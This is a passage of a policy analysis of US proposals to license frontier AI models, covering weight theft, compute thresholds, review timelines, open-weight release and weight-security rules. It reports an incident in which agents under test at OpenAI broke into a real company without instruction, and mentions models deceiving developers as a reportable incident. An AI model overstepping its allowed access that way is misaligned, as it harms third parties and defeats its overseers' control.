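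The incident is strong evidence of the ability described in the senators' first claim. A developer was testing whether its models could hack, and during the test they hacked a real company. Someone who wanted to do harm could presumably have used similar agents to do this deliberately.

### Have adversaries stolen the models?

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model, though the documented cases come close in various ways.

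The earliest case is the LLaMA leak of March 2023. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked an older Mistral model. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders, and neither model was the best of its time.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the computers on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public about the breach. The case shows why an absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred.

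The clearest case involving China is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, so they would have helped a rival train its own models, but they did not include model weights.

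A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by collecting a large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026, alleging that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and its later report on misuse lists distillation as one of seven categories. Distillation is cheaper than espionage but produces an imperfect copy. Better security for the weights would not stop it, because distillation uses the answers that the company sells.

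The senators' concern about buying has held up better than their concern about theft. At the September hearing, Allen said that one Chinese chipmaker had reportedly had 800 people work for more than two years on replacing American technology to avoid export controls. The American agency that enforces those controls had about 300 employees. He told the senators that cutting its budget would be a grave error.

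But Anthropic was selling Claude Code to the public, so the hackers who used it did not need to buy chips or steal a model. Attackers in the British agency's report used open models or illegally resold access. A spy needs the weights to remove a model's safeguards or study how it works, but an account and a good cover story may be enough for an ordinary attack. This weakens the argument that adversaries would get American models mainly through theft, although a stolen copy would still be worse than a misused account.

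The case for preventing theft rests on the harm a theft would do and on how much governments want the technology, since there is no record of successful thefts. That is a reasonable basis for security rules, and the rules should be in place before a leading model is first stolen, because no law could get the copy back.

### The risk the evidence supports best

Of the four risks in the April 2024 framework, the cyber risk now has by far the best evidence. States and criminals have used AI in real attacks, and models have broken into real systems during tests. No one has yet proved that such attacks will reach the scale the senators had in mind.

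The evidence for biological weapons risk is the second strongest, and it has grown since 2024. AI now helps both novices and experts with biology tasks done on a computer. In the best trial of laboratory work, models that are already out of date gave modest help at most. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than any known cyberattack has, so a regulator could sensibly put biology first despite having less evidence. The evidence for chemical and nuclear risks is mostly expert warnings, as it was in 2024.

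The July break-in also bears on a danger that the senators left out. They had written about people who intend harm, but nobody at OpenAI intended harm. The agents attacked another company while pursuing a goal connected with their own test, which resembles the "risk from model autonomy" that MIRI had asked the senators to cover. The loss of control was limited, with no sign that the agents were trying to escape from OpenAI for good or copy themselves elsewhere. But it happened during testing, before the question of a license to release them would have come up.

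The senators had heard some discussion of this possibility. Hassan opened the 2023 hearing by asking for AI that could not easily behave in unexpected, harmful ways, and Alstott told her that methods for understanding models' inner workings had to keep up as models grew more powerful. Murdick favored research and monitoring, but thought there was still "some time" before anything like Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. That was a fair judgment given what models could do in 2023.

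S. 5616 was slightly broader than the framework on this point. Its definition of red-teaming includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" if they relate to one of the listed weapons or to cyber risks. An agent that hacks a company without instructions would seem to qualify. The Commerce Department could therefore have written standards that made developers test for this, though the bill did not require it to. An agent that deceived its developers without hacking anything would still have fallen outside the definition.

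## Which models would have been covered?

Blumenthal and Hawley defined the models they wanted to license only by example, citing GPT-4 as a "sophisticated" general-purpose model and facial recognition as a high-risk use. AGORA's copy of the Romney group's framework defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train and is also either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

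The Romney group's framework could therefore never require a license for a small facial recognition model or a cheap program for designing molecules, however dangerous the program's output. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with even 10^25 operations and found none. The part of the Romney test about dangerous specialties therefore covered no publicly known biology model. It would apply only if someone spent as much on a specialized model as companies spend on their largest chatbots.

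### Counting operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (roughly, per number in the weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterward. So:

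training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's published figure. That is 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold, so the Romney group's license would not have applied. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, just above the threshold.

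Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training several such models, explains that the formula counts only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model above used 50 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. Two models that take up the same disk space can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

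S. 5616 refers only to the "total quantity of compute power" with which a model is trained and does not specify how to count it. Epoch AI counts the final training run and leaves out the experiments that come before it, which can be a large share of a company's computing. Commerce would have had to decide whether to do the same, and its decision could have determined whether a model near the threshold was covered.

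### GPT-4 and the 2024 line

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to apply the formula to GPT-4. Epoch AI instead estimated from the hardware and the length of the training run that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. GPT-4, the only general-purpose model that Blumenthal and Hawley named, was therefore probably exempt under the Romney group's test. It could conceivably have crossed the threshold, because Epoch labels the estimate "likely," meaning that it should be right to within a factor of ten.

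The Romney group said it aimed to cover only future models, and Epoch AI's data fits that aim. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in that data to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, two months after the senators introduced S. 5616.

GPT-4 would have made a poor fixed standard too. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. The original GPT-4 scores 126, while Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model whose weights Google published in March 2025, scores 131 and used about a ninth of GPT-4's training compute. If "sophisticated" had meant "as capable as GPT-4," then within two years the first framework would have required a license for a model that anyone could download. If it had meant "among the best available," the oversight body would have had to keep redefining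 the term.

### The data center rule

S. 5616 also required owners to report any data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The training compute such a site can supply can be estimated with a second method, which *Thomson* uses alongside the first. This method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of that speed they actually reach.

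A site on the borderline would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and at 40 percent of full speed the same site would need 29 days. It would contain about 44,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at the speed *Thomson* assumes for them. Chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers, and the bill does not specify a level of precision, so the number of chips that would trigger a report is also uncertain.

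A site with half the computing capacity that triggers reporting could still train a covered model in 58 days at 40 percent of top speed. The reporting definition also applies only to machines in one place, and a company could divide the work among several sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcome of its own attempts, suits this arrangement because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

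Still, the rule would easily have covered the biggest data centers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured capacity in training runs the size of GPT-4's. The largest data center could do more than 20 of these a month, equivalent to about four runs at the 10^26 threshold. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, enough for about 47 runs at the threshold.

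### How many models are over the line

In Epoch AI's data from August 2026, at least three models exceed 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both companies are American, and neither has published the weights of any of the three, according to the same data. The Romney group proposed its tiers partly to decide which models a developer could release openly, but every open-weight model with an estimate in Epoch's data is below 10^26 operations.

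Most models are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) found that the median among 37 notable models from 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, or one twenty-fifth of the threshold.

The count of three models above the threshold is probably too low, because developers have become more secretive. Epoch has no estimate for most of the leading closed models since mid-2025, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which had the highest scores in the August data. A 2025 list gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which would add a third developer, but the newer data have no figure for it.

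The published estimates are also rough. In 2025 Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but has since revised the figure to 3.8 × 10^26, above it. Epoch warns that its "speculative" estimates, such as the one for Grok 4, could be off by a factor of 30. The government would have better information if it could see a company's training records, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on self-reported figures.

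In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count each large training run once, even if the developer later releases several versions of the model. S. 5616 could have produced more notices than these counts suggest, because it also defines companies that fine-tune a covered model as developers.

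Secrecy may not be the only reason the known count is so far behind the projection. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put a lot of computing into experiments on training more efficiently. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, which expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

### Does compute measure danger?

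| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations | Over 10^26? | Epoch capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No | 126 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes | 138 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Yes | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Probably not | 150 |
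| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | 150 |

These figures, all from Epoch AI, point to a problem with regulating models by training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores well above GPT-4.5 with about a fortieth of the training compute. Even if the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is ten times too low, the model stays just under the threshold. An American office applying the Romney test would have reviewed GPT-4.5 but not the more capable model, which anyone could download. A high score on general tests does not prove that a model can help build a weapon, but it seems unlikely that GPT-4.5 needed review more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

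One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, as both MIRI and the opponents of licensing had pointed out. Another is that newer models use more computation after training. A "reasoning" model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can run it many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length. Neither President Biden's order nor the European Union's AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25, counts this later computation.

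*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference compute in any measure of a model's performance. That would be difficult in a rule about release, since nobody knows beforehand how much compute people will use. A regulator could more easily give the model plenty of time to reason during testing, but this helps only with models that are tested.

Distillation creates another gap. A company could train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and train a much smaller one on its answers. The small model might take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the company could release much of the large model's ability without notifying the government, unless Commerce decided to count the large model's training as part of the small one's.

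Compute can be defended as a threshold because it was only supposed to select models for a closer look. Under the Romney framework, a model above the threshold could still get a license if it had good safeguards, so including a harmless model would take its developer some time and money but would not keep it off the market. Compute is also a fairly good indicator of capability among models of the same generation. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true figure it knew. It did not try this with reasoning models, which now matter most, because the relationship between compute and scores may be different for them.

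#### Revising the number

The bill, S. 5616, would have made the framework's regular review of the compute threshold slow. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do in the listed areas of risk, and only Congress could adopt them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so it could grow 25-fold between recommendations, even if Congress acted on each one immediately.

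It is also unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. The DeepSeek example suggests lowering it, as MIRI had asked. But if Epoch's projection is right, even the present threshold would cover hundreds of models by 2030, which is a reason to raise it. The European Union has the same problem with its lower threshold of 10^25. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26. No single threshold can keep the list short and also catch every dangerous model. Commerce could have recommended a definition based on tested abilities instead, but then a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law applied to it.

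#### Revenue instead of compute

Some later proposals base coverage on the company as well as the model. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 House bill, puts its main duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These companies would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire a licensed outside auditor.

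Revenue is easier to check than compute, because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold does not become outdated when training gets cheaper. It also addresses the complaint that licensing would crush start-ups, since those below the threshold would be exempt from those duties. But a company can raise billions from investors and train an enormous model before it has many customers. A developer that gives its models away may never reach $500 million in revenue, even if millions of people use them.

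Whether revenue is a good test for coverage depends on the purpose of the law. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted companies to answer for harm to their customers, and revenue is a fair guide to how many people a company can affect and how much it can afford to pay. The Romney group was worried that a single model could help someone kill large numbers of people, a risk that has very little to do with the developer's sales.

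## Would a license before release have worked?

No American company has needed a license to release an AI model, so the evidence on how well licensing would work is indirect. Some of it comes from the speed of new releases and from what tests can find. The rest comes from the voluntary federal reviews that President Trump set up in June 2026, which some observers regard as de facto licensing.

### Could officials have judged a model in time?

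S. 5616 would have given officials up to 90 days to review a model, which is a long time by the standards of late 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If Google had filed a notice for each model on its actual release date and officials had used the full 90 days, the first review would have ended around the end of December, with the other three still open.

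The bill capped reviews at 90 days and let officials skip a review altogether. They would probably have had to skip many. Epoch AI's projection implies nearly 60 new models above the compute threshold each year until 2030. If the office had given each one a full 90-day review, it would have had about 14 reviews open at any time. It could have hired 50 experts outside the civil service rules, or three or four per review, as well as other staff.

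Ninety days seems enough for the review in S. 5616, under which officials would mainly have graded the developer's own results against a scoring guide. Checking those results by experiment would take much longer than grading them. The teams in RAND's study of biological attack plans worked for seven weeks, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight, not counting the time to recruit people and analyze the data. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, companies had replaced the models in the trial. An office that wanted evidence of this quality would usually have to rely on tests of a model's predecessor.

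Tests are also better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. If a model gives correct instructions for a nerve agent, officials know it can do so, but a refusal shows only that one attempt failed. If testers make 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, they can conclude, by the usual 95 percent standard, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar attempts would succeed. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, there would still be a 5 percent chance that every test attempt failed (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), yet about 3,000 of a million similar attempts by real users could succeed. Attackers also look for methods that the testers missed instead of choosing their attempts at random, and once one attacker finds such a method, others can copy it.

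Test results can also go out of date after release, when people connect the model to new tools, let it reason for longer, or train it further. A test at release also comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

A license would probably have caught some plainly dangerous models, which would have helped somewhat even though officials could not honestly have called the others safe. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because of its test results, but a less cautious company might have done so only if an official insisted.

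### The executive order of June 2026

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. The IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, calls the order a sign of a pivot toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security, in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The federal government had previously been so concerned about overregulation that it actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

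The order had much the same purpose as the Romney group's framework, but without the legal force. A company could decline a review, and the order stated that it did not require a license.

Even so, Hashim and colleagues think that federal practice already resembles licensing. They write that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. The best evidence for their view is the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 that same month. It showed other companies what might happen if officials disliked a model, and they may not have regarded the next review as optional.

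In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. That criticism makes sense only if the government already has substantial power to block such a release.

The administration says that companies cooperate by choice. The order makes the reviews voluntary, and the White House still seeks commitments from companies instead of asking for a licensing law. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* similarly says that developers have "partnered with" a federal testing center to evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI has good reason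 to stay on friendly terms with the government, so its wording is weak evidence of how free the companies feel.

Both accounts are partly right. No statute requires a company to wait for approval, but the government has shown that it can take a model off the market. A company subject to that power has some of the burdens of licensing without protections like the explanation and appeal that S. 5616 would have provided. The bill would also have limited officials to considering five kinds of risk, whereas an administration that relies on informal pressure can object to a model for any reason, including a political one.

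The order has given mixed results as a trial of licensing. Companies have kept releasing models quickly, so federal reviews need not halt the industry. But the companies might have moved more slowly if a law had made them wait. Outsiders also can learn little from the trial about whether the reviews make models safer. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do. The coalition said the voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to," so it wanted the government to set binding standards.

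### Who should have granted it?

The Romney group offered Congress four options for the oversight entity. The least familiar is a body modeled on CFIUS, the committee President Ford created in 1975 to examine foreign investment in the United States. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other voting members represent eight departments and offices, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. When a foreign company wants to buy an American business with sensitive technology, the two companies usually file a confidential notice. The committee has 45 days to review the deal and can spend another 45 investigating it. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions, or send it to the president, who has 15 days to decide and is the only one who can block it.

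The power to negotiate conditions would suit AI models well. A committee could let a company sell access to a model but not publish the weights, much as the framework's tiers were supposed to do. The main drawback is that the process is slow. Its three stages can take 105 days, and companies that run out of time often withdraw their notice and file again. The committee opened its review of the purchase behind TikTok in 2019, two years after the deal closed, and had still not settled the matter when Congress passed a law on the app in April 2024. The government can order a buyer to sell a company years after a deal, but it could not recover model weights once they had been published online.

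The Department of Energy was the strongest candidate on expertise in 2024 because it had the national laboratories. The Department of Commerce had NIST, whose AI Safety Institute was only a few months old when the senators published their framework. That institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center that OpenAI mentions, so Commerce now has experience of its own. A new agency would have had to recruit its entire staff in competition with companies that pay far more.

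The need for classified knowledge also favored Energy. To check whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, which is often classified. OpenAI argues that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, its weapons expertise or its secure computing. Commerce has little of this compared with Energy, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which is presumably why S. 5616 would have required eight other bodies to lend it staff. But secrecy makes an official's decision harder to question. A company told that its model had failed a classified test might not learn enough to fix the problem, and the public would have to take the result on trust.

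Independence was a problem for all four. Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and Energy's laboratories are customers and research partners of the companies they would be judging. The history of nuclear power suggests that such arrangements go badly. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress decided that one agency should not do both and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the remaining work later went to the Department of Energy. A body like CFIUS would not have been tied to any single department's interests, but it would have left the final decision to the president.

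This history supports creating a new agency, the option closest to the "independent oversight body" in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. But new agencies take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. A new agency may also lose its independence. In 2025 President Trump fired members of several commissions whom Congress had tried to protect from dismissal.

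Hawley and Blumenthal dropped the independent body when they wrote S. 2938 and chose the Department of Energy instead. That choice makes sense for a testing program, particularly since the bill's text on Congress.wiki would also require the department to propose ways to monitor AI hardware automatically and continuously. The Romney group's later choice of Commerce, with staff on loan from Energy, looks like the best compromise for a license that had to start soon. Commerce could handle the companies while specialists with security clearances tested for weapons risks. The plan's weakness was that the same department would have both promoted and policed the industry.

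### What would have happened to open-weight models?

A model may be safe enough to offer on a company's website but too dangerous to let anyone download. The framework's tiered license could treat these two kinds of release differently, which a yes-or-no license could not.

Imagine that two American models are each trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first is good at translation and office work but poor at science. Its developer notifies the oversight entity before training, builds in safeguards, protects the weights from theft, and submits the finished model for evaluation. Testers find that it gives a beginner no more help with weapons than a search engine does, even after they retrain it to answer every question. Officials grant the lowest tier of license, and the developer publishes the weights. People all over the world download them within hours. If someone discovers a year later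 that the model is better at chemistry than anyone thought, officials can revoke the license, but the downloaded copies will remain.

The second model is excellent at biology. Its developer has followed the same steps, and on the company's servers the model refuses dangerous requests while other software flags suspicious ones. But when testers remove these protections, the model can guide a trained biologist through difficult parts of making a pathogen. Officials might let the developer sell the model to vetted laboratories or offer the public a limited version with strict filters, but they would not let the developer publish the weights.

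The second model would pass or fail depending on how its developer planned to release it. Officials would need two sets of tests, with and without safeguards, as MIRI recommended in its response to the framework. The senators asked only whether the safeguards were "sufficient". They did not mention this difference or explain how a model could move from one tier to another. The second model's developer would have good reason to apply again as soon as someone abroad published a model that was equally good at biology.

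#### The case for open release

In his executive order, President Biden asked for a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024, about three months after the Romney group's framework. The agency saw considerable benefits in open release. Small companies, universities and nonprofits can build on a model they could never afford to train. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to a technology company, and outside researchers can study the weights directly for flaws.

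NTIA thought officials should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, keep evaluating it, and be ready to act.

NTIA, an agency in the department the senators later chose, disagreed with them on a narrower question than the tiered license as a whole. Both wanted to leave existing models alone, but they differed on whether the government should create the power to restrict a future model before it had evidence that such a model was dangerous. NTIA's approach avoids burdening harmless models, but the first clear evidence of danger might come from a model that a developer had already published.

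#### Models from abroad

The larger difficulty is that the best open-weight models are now Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

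If those gaps hold, keeping an American model's weights private would delay free access to similar abilities by roughly three to seven months, until someone abroad published a comparable model. How much that delay helps depends on the risk. In a few months, software companies can fix many of the flaws that a new model can find, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine takes longer. The gaps might also widen under a license. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of training their models on its models' answers, and if that practice has helped them keep up, restricting an American model to vetted customers could slow them down.

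Raschka's estimate of three months is about the length of a full 90-day review, so an American company that had to wait for one could lose most of its lead over Kimi before it could sell its model. It would still have the stronger model in-house, and it would face no disadvantage against American competitors under the same rule. But critics who said licensing would help China had a better argument in 2026 than in 2023, when the leading open-weight models came from American companies such as Meta.

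An American license cannot solve this problem, because American officials have little power over a company in Beijing. S. 5616 did cover foreign developers. It applied to any "person", defined as any individual or entity, who trained a large enough model that users in the United States could access. The bill would have required a Chinese company to send the Commerce Department its test results before publishing a covered model, but the company could have ignored the law unless it had staff or assets in the United States.

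The bill's definitions would also have given American companies a reason to leave a foreign model unchanged, even when further training would have made it safer. A cloud company that fine-tuned a covered Chinese model would have counted as a developer and would have had to test it before selling access. If the company offered the model unchanged, it would not have counted as a developer, so the bill's rules on deployment would not have applied to it.

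### Three bills from late 2026

Several later proposals would also let officials block a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would combine this power with a duty of care for AI companies. As of December 4, Hashim and colleagues considered three other proposals the serious ones. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Their sponsors largely agree on who should hold the power to block a release, but differ on who should do the testing and whether a company must wait for permission.

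| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat, California) | Representatives Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia), Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) |
| Who checks models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
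| Before release | Developer must obtain approval | Model must meet government safety standards; the Commerce secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards; government can block a dangerous model |

Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the Romney group's original license. He introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, for what his office called "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Like Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023, he said Congress had failed on social media and must not fail again.

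His bill would leave the testing to independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check a developer's safety work. Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on them too. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed, defends this approach by arguing that adequate tests "don't exist yet," so funding a government center to run them would not be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* replies that no private market for such checking exists yet either. It recommends that the government do the job first and hand it over gradually if good private firms appear. That order seems safer, because a government that had never done any testing would find it hard to judge a private tester's work.

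Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from a broader proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act largely avoided the problem of judging each model in time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, one outside organization would assess whether a large developer had an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the company was following it. Commerce would step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

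This is much faster for companies than a review of every release. But a company can follow a good plan and still produce a dangerous model, and officials may not recognize an imminent catastrophe until it is too late to block anything. The July version tried to give them earlier warning by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) includes among these incidents the theft of model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Three of the four kinds of incident must be reported even if no harm has happened. The July version also required a yearly federal report on whether auditors were still independent of the companies they audited, a sensible precaution when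 a developer brings in its own auditor.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest into the companies, placing government evaluators there to test models before internal use as well as before release. This would deal with much of the timing problem, since officials would already be familiar with a model when its developer wanted to sell it. It would also close the gap on internal use that MIRI had pointed out. The risk is regulatory capture, which worried Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023, since the evaluators would spend every day at the company they were judging.

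The draft would also allow CAISI to require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI policy proposal, reports that OpenAI says it sees early signs of AI speeding up its own development and expects this to increase competitive pressure. A license that applied only at release could not slow that process, because it would not cover companies' internal use of their models.

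In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models." Under the draft, this power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, the evaluators' regular work might not begin until the middle of 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have little of the testing it needs to decide when to do so.

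None of the three bills gives the United States much control over a model developed in China. The SAFE AI Act depends on access to the company, which a foreign developer can refuse. A license like Schiff's could keep a foreign company from selling its model openly to Americans, but it could not remove published weights from the internet.

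## What developers would have had to do to protect model weights

Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so a rule has to prevent theft while the developer still controls every copy. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had no such rule. The Romney group's framework had two sentences on the subject, and S. 5616 expanded them into a short section that left the hard decisions to the government's cybersecurity agency.

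### How the wording changed

AGORA's copy of the 2023 framework does not contain the words "cybersecurity" or "weights", but two of its provisions bear on model security. Developers would have needed a risk management program to get a license, and the oversight body could have required that program to address theft. The export controls would have restricted companies from sending models to adversaries, but they would not have stopped a spy from stealing one. The lack of an explicit security requirement is a little surprising, because witnesses at the senators' own hearing in July 2023 had urged Congress to make developers protect their models.

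The Romney group's text, in AGORA's copy, would require developers to follow cybersecurity standards "to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen." A premature leak could come from an employee or an early tester without any hacking, as probably happened with LLaMA. "Ensure" is a very strong word, since no security expert would promise that theft is impossible. Developers could also be required to report on how they had implemented the standards. The senators did not say who would write the standards or which thieves they had to stop, though protection against an amateur hacker costs far less than protection against a foreign intelligence service.

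The framework kept this duty separate from the license, which depended only on a model's safeguards against the four weapons risks. One could argue that a model is not safeguarded if anyone can steal and retrain it, but the wording points to the model's behavior rather than the security of its weights.

Under Section 7 of S. 5616, as published by the U.S. Senate, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would "develop or identify" standards to safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information." It would work with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the new office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to implement the standards and report to the office on how they had done so. The office's reporting procedures "may also include ways" to verify those reports, but because verification was optional, the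 office could have relied entirely on companies' own accounts of their security.

The bill does not define "other sensitive information," which presumably includes the methods a company uses to train its models. These are much harder to guard than weights, which are a very large set of files that a company can lock away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a training method is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. A standard that covered both equally would have been difficult to write.

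### Where section 7 falls short

Section 7 sets no deadline for CISA's standard, although almost everything else the bill asked officials to write was due within one year, including the red-teaming standards, the test for dangerous outputs and the vetting rules for chip sellers. The Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines for developers' duties, but developers could not have implemented a standard that CISA had not written, and CISA does not answer to the Secretary. The office might therefore have had its reporting procedures ready on time while companies still had nothing to report. The phrase "develop or identify" reduces the risk of delay somewhat, because it would have let CISA adopt an existing standard instead of writing a new one.

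The penalties are also weaker than those for defying a ban on release. A company that ignored the standards would risk a court order and fines of up to $1 million a day, or about $1.1 billion over three years, but no prison term. Fines that large would ruin a small developer, but a company that spends $10 billion on AI in the same period might find it cheaper to pay them than to rebuild its data centers, although a court order would be harder to ignore.

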